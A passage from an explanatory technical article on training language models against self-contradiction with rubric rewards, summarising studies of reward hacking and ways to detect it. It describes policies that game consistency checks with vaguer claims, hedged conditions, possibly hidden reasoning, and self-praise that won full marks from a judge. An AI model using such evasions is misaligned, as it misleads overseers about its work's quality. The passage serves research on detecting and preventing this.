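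With the limits in place, average scores on seven tests were 1.7 to 3.5 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, depending on the model. The largest gain is less reliable than it looks, because about two-thirds of it comes from solving five more problems on a 30-problem mathematics contest. Training took roughly 40% longer.

This method addresses facts that the model knows but gets wrong midway through a long argument. In one model, the share of questions with such errors fell from 22.8% to 16.9% after training. The share with a step that conflicts with its context, the category closest to self-contradiction, rose slightly from 7.1% to 7.7%. Agreement between rollouts doesn't seem to be a substitute for comparing the claims within a single rollout.

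Only 71% to 76% of the policy's contradiction verdicts matched GPT-4.1's labels. Hu and colleagues found that the policy judged a larger share of steps consistent as training went on, but part of that rise could reflect a change in how it judges.

### Penalties that a model writes during training

The check can also come from a model that writes new penalties as problems appear during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a reward model that predicts which reply people would prefer. Every five steps, a second model reads 32 recent rollouts and can propose one new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then checks every rollout for that habit and subtracts 0.5 each time it finds it.

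In a creative-writing run, a model reading ordinary rollouts found two kinds of inconsistency that nobody had told it to look for. The run's first penalty was for "circular pseudo-profound dialogue", in which characters exchange lines that contradict each other or go in circles, such as "I want to die" answered by "You are dead". A penalty added at step 110 covered stories that change a character's name partway through.

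Under the decision rule given earlier, the second is usually a self-contradiction, but the first usually isn't, because two characters may disagree without the author asserting both views. After 200 steps, the policy scored 60.5 on an outside writing test, compared with 54.8 for one trained without penalties. The run had 15 penalties, many of them for padding and excessive length, so how much these two contributed is unknown.

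Automatic penalties can also work against a consistency check. In a counselling run, the second model added one penalty for disclaimers before an observation and another for questions wrapped in qualifying clauses. These may be faults in a counsellor's reply, but in medical or legal advice a similar penalty could discourage the qualifiers that keep an answer consistent. A developer who combines automatic penalties with a consistency check should read each new penalty before it takes effect.

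### How close these runs come

The table compares the recent runs with a check on the claims in one answer.

| Run | What the grader compares | Both texts in the final answer? | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Reasoning and chosen option | No | Correct choice |
| Cao and colleagues | Reasoning and answer | No | Correct answer and format |
| Zheng and colleagues | Conversation, plan and reply | No | Similarity to a real reply |
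| Hu and colleagues | Steps in different rollouts | No | Correct answer |
| Baldo and colleagues | Lines within one story | Yes | Predicted preference |

The difference in the main reward probably matters most. In the multiple-choice runs, contradictory reasoning didn't raise the score, because only the final choice counted and choosing two options when one was right scored zero. The counselling reward similarly ignored the plan. A consistency term in these runs only had to favour consistent outputs over inconsistent ones that otherwise scored the same. But a rubric can score an answer higher for contradicting itself, as in the stroke example, so the check has to outweigh that gain.

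The comparison is also easier in multiple choice, where Lin and colleagues' checker looks for one of a few lettered options. A checker for medical advice has to find two incompatible statements among dozens of claims, and the detectors tested on that task miss far more contradictions. The small checker's 94% detection rate in the multiple-choice run therefore does not show how well the same model would do on a long answer.

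A direct test would not be hard to run. A developer could train three policies on the same rubrics: one without the consistency check, one with it, and one that loses the same amount of credit on randomly chosen answers. The third is needed because random flags sometimes prevented cheating as well as a realistic monitor did in the coding experiments described earlier. People who don't know which policy wrote each answer would count the contradictions and judge the accuracy. Many of the prompts should have more than one plausible answer, since those are the prompts where contradiction can earn more reward.

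### Passing the check without becoming consistent

A policy can avoid flags by removing its contradictions, or by changing its answers so that the check no longer finds them. The next table gives examples of the second kind, with the evidence for each.

| Change | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer and simpler claims | The answer names a cause but no longer explains it | Observed in reasoning |
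| Vaguer wording | "A problem with the blood supply is responsible" | Something similar observed in reasoning |
| The conflict moves into a condition | "The cause is a blocked artery. In some such cases, the cause is bleeding." | Inferred |
| The second claim is only implied | The answer diagnoses a blocked artery but recommends the treatment for bleeding | Inferred |
| The answer vouches for itself | "All parts of this assessment agree" | Observed with rubric items, not with a consistency check |

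The evidence for the first two comes from Lin and colleagues. When they left out the first training stage, responses became much shorter and the policy increasingly discussed the options in general terms, even for questions that needed detailed analysis. A judge model rated these responses lower in quality. The researchers think the policy learned that simple reasoning was safer, and that it may have hidden more complex reasoning to avoid penalties. They did not directly test whether it hid reasoning.

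Weak checkers made this worse. A checker with 1.5 billion parameters found only 40% of the inconsistencies that a stronger model identified, and training against it produced simpler, more superficial responses. A checker made of fixed text patterns lowered accuracy by 11.4% and led to short responses written to match the patterns.

Some pressure towards fewer claims could help in rubric training, where Mahmoud and colleagues found longer answers with more errors. But the policy may drop the wrong claims. Points listed in the rubric earn credit, so the policy loses the least reward by dropping claims that no item covers, which may include a warning or an exception. Dropping these could make an answer shorter and more consistent but less safe.

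The most worrying change is making contradictory claims conditional, because the judge has to exempt genuine conditional advice. The judge can tell the two apart by checking whether the answer states which feature of the case would settle the condition. "If the scan shows bleeding, withhold the drug" does this, but "in some such cases" does not and should earn no credit towards an item that requires a diagnosis.

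The penalty for unclear reasoning in the multiple-choice runs suggests another defence. A separate model could read each answer and write down the single conclusion the answer reaches on each main question. If the model can't find one, the answer would get no credit on that question. The answer should not also be penalised, as it would be under Lin and colleagues' rule, because an honest answer about a doubtful case may not reach a single conclusion.

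The last row of the table comes from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*. They first trained small Qwen models on answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise the score, then trained them with rubric rewards. By step 600, keyword searches found references to the rubric or claims of correctness in 75% of one policy's responses. When asked to derive a physics formula, that policy gave no derivation but described its response as complete, correct and at least 7,000 words long, and the judge gave it full marks. Another policy supplied actual formulas for the same task and scored 0.65.

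A sentence such as "there are no contradictions in this answer" could influence a consistency judge in the same way. Requiring the judge to quote two conflicting sentences helps only when it reports a contradiction, because it can still answer "no contradiction" without checking carefully or quoting anything. The instructions should therefore tell the judge to ignore any claims in an answer about its own quality.

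How a policy starts out also matters. The researchers compared that policy with one that, instead of copying the larger model's complete answers, wrote its own and learned to match the larger model's word probabilities at each point. Only 1.7% of the second policy's responses matched the keyword search at step 600. Before training with a consistency check, a developer should search the policy's starting answers and any example answers for self-praise and evasive phrases, because the reward can only reinforce habits that the policy already shows at least sometimes.

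### Regrading with a stricter judge

The simplest way to tell real improvement from evasion is to grade some of the same answers again with better instructions or a stronger judge. In the *OPD Before RL* experiments, Wang and colleagues regraded answers with the judge from training, but told it to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote the content that met each item. The policy's mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing credit for missing or empty quotes lowered it further, to 0.40.

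So most of the drop came from changing the instructions and didn't require a stronger model, which makes a stricter prompt the easiest thing to try first. The old scores also hid how little the policy could still learn. In 41% of prompt groups, all eight responses received full rubric credit, so GRPO had no differences to learn from unless another part of the reward varied.

The researchers regraded only the responses that the keyword search had caught, and the rest kept their old scores. The search would have missed empty answers that didn't contain the keywords, so 0.40 may still be too high. The other policy's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is weak evidence that its answers were sound, because the researchers regraded so few of them. For a consistency check, a random sample of all answers is better than a sample of suspicious ones.

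A stronger judge is still useful when the everyday detector misses contradictions that are only implied. The developer should keep this judge out of the reward, because if its verdicts affect training, the policy can adapt to it too, and it will no longer be an independent measure.

### Finding when the evasion began

It helps to know when a policy started to exploit the check, because earlier checkpoints may still be usable. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training setup called CHERRL to study this. They add a known flaw to a rubric reward, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words, and record the reward with and without the bonus. They then track two quantities at each step t:

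$$G(t)=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(r^{\text{flawed}}_i-r^{\text{clean}}_i\big) \qquad\qquad M(t)=\frac{\text{high-scoring answers with the trick}}{\text{all high-scoring answers}}$$

G is the average reward that the N answers at that step get from the flaw, and M is how common the trick is among the highest-scoring answers. Hacking begins when smoothed versions of both pass their thresholds. Because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 pairs and used the most frequent result.

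The second quantity helps prevent false alarms, since a gap between two rewards could have other causes. For a consistency check, the clean reward could be the rubric score after a stronger judge has checked a sample of answers for contradictions. G would then be the credit that the regular detector failed to remove. The trick could be any of the patterns in the table above, such as putting a second diagnosis in a vague condition.

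Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight CHERRL runs, none of which involved contradictions. Hacking began at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478, so a 200-step pilot run would have missed half of these cases. In all but one of the six runs, the trick became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. In the exception, the trick required a rigid format that was hard for the model to write. Checking every 100 steps could therefore miss a new trick while it is still rare.

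Tricks tended to appear earlier when they were already more common in good answers relative to bad ones. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 and took more than 450 steps to appear, while the three tricks that appeared before step 120 had ratios from 0.91 to 1.09. Six runs are too few to establish a precise rule, but the measure is easy to apply to evasive phrases.

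Suppose 100 of 1,000 early answers contain "in some cases", and 60 of those score well. Of the other 900, 400 score well. The odds ratio is (60 × 500) / (40 × 400), or about 1.9. If training follows the pattern in CHERRL, the policy would probably start overusing the phrase early in training, so the developer should watch it from the start. The phrase may be appropriate in these early answers, and its use in them is the baseline for judging later increases.

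The researchers also built an agent that reads training logs, compares early and late answers, and runs its own calculations to find when hacking began. Its best version found the start in all six runs. Five of its estimates were within 16 steps of the reference and the sixth was 82 steps late. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed half the runs, and giving one of them the reward scores did not help. A vague condition looks harmless in a single answer, and the problem becomes visible only when similar conditions appear in hundreds of answers. All six runs contained hacking, so this test could not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

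### Reading samples and counting claims

People should repeat the earlier labelling procedure, with its mix of flagged and unflagged answers, throughout training. They should not know how far training has progressed, because their expectations may influence their labels.

The unflagged sample has to be fairly large because contradictions are rare. Suppose 1% of unflagged answers contradict themselves at the start and the developer wants to detect a rise to 5%. The developer could read 100 unflagged answers at each review and investigate if four or more contradict themselves. This catches the rise 74% of the time and raises a false alarm in about 2% of reviews. Reading 200 answers with a threshold of six catches the rise 94% of the time. These figures assume that the readers find every contradiction, which they won't.

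Counting the claims in each answer helps explain a fall in flags. If flags drop from 5% of answers to 2% while the average answer shrinks from 60 claims to 30, the number of flags per 10,000 claims falls only from 8.3 to 6.7. Most of the drop in flagged answers then comes from making fewer claims, and the developer can check whether the missing claims were padding or useful advice.

Qualifiers need a similar count. A rise in phrases such as "may" or "in some cases" could mean that the policy is adding conditions that mask contradictions, while a fall could mean that false alarms are discouraging careful answers. Raw counts can't separate good qualifiers from bad ones, so someone has to read examples. A useful summary is the share of qualifiers that name a specific condition, such as an age, a date or a test result. If the total rises but this share falls, the new qualifiers are probably evasive.

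Retraining the detector after finding a new trick may not end the problem. Baldo and colleagues used the bad habits from their counselling run to create about 15,000 new training examples for their reward model. The new model was about as accurate as the old one on ordinary test data. A policy trained on it still learned to exploit it, mostly through different habits, and the policy's score on an outside test again rose and then fell. A developer who retrains a consistency detector should therefore repeat the regrading and human review with the new version, starting from a checkpoint from before the policy learned the trick.
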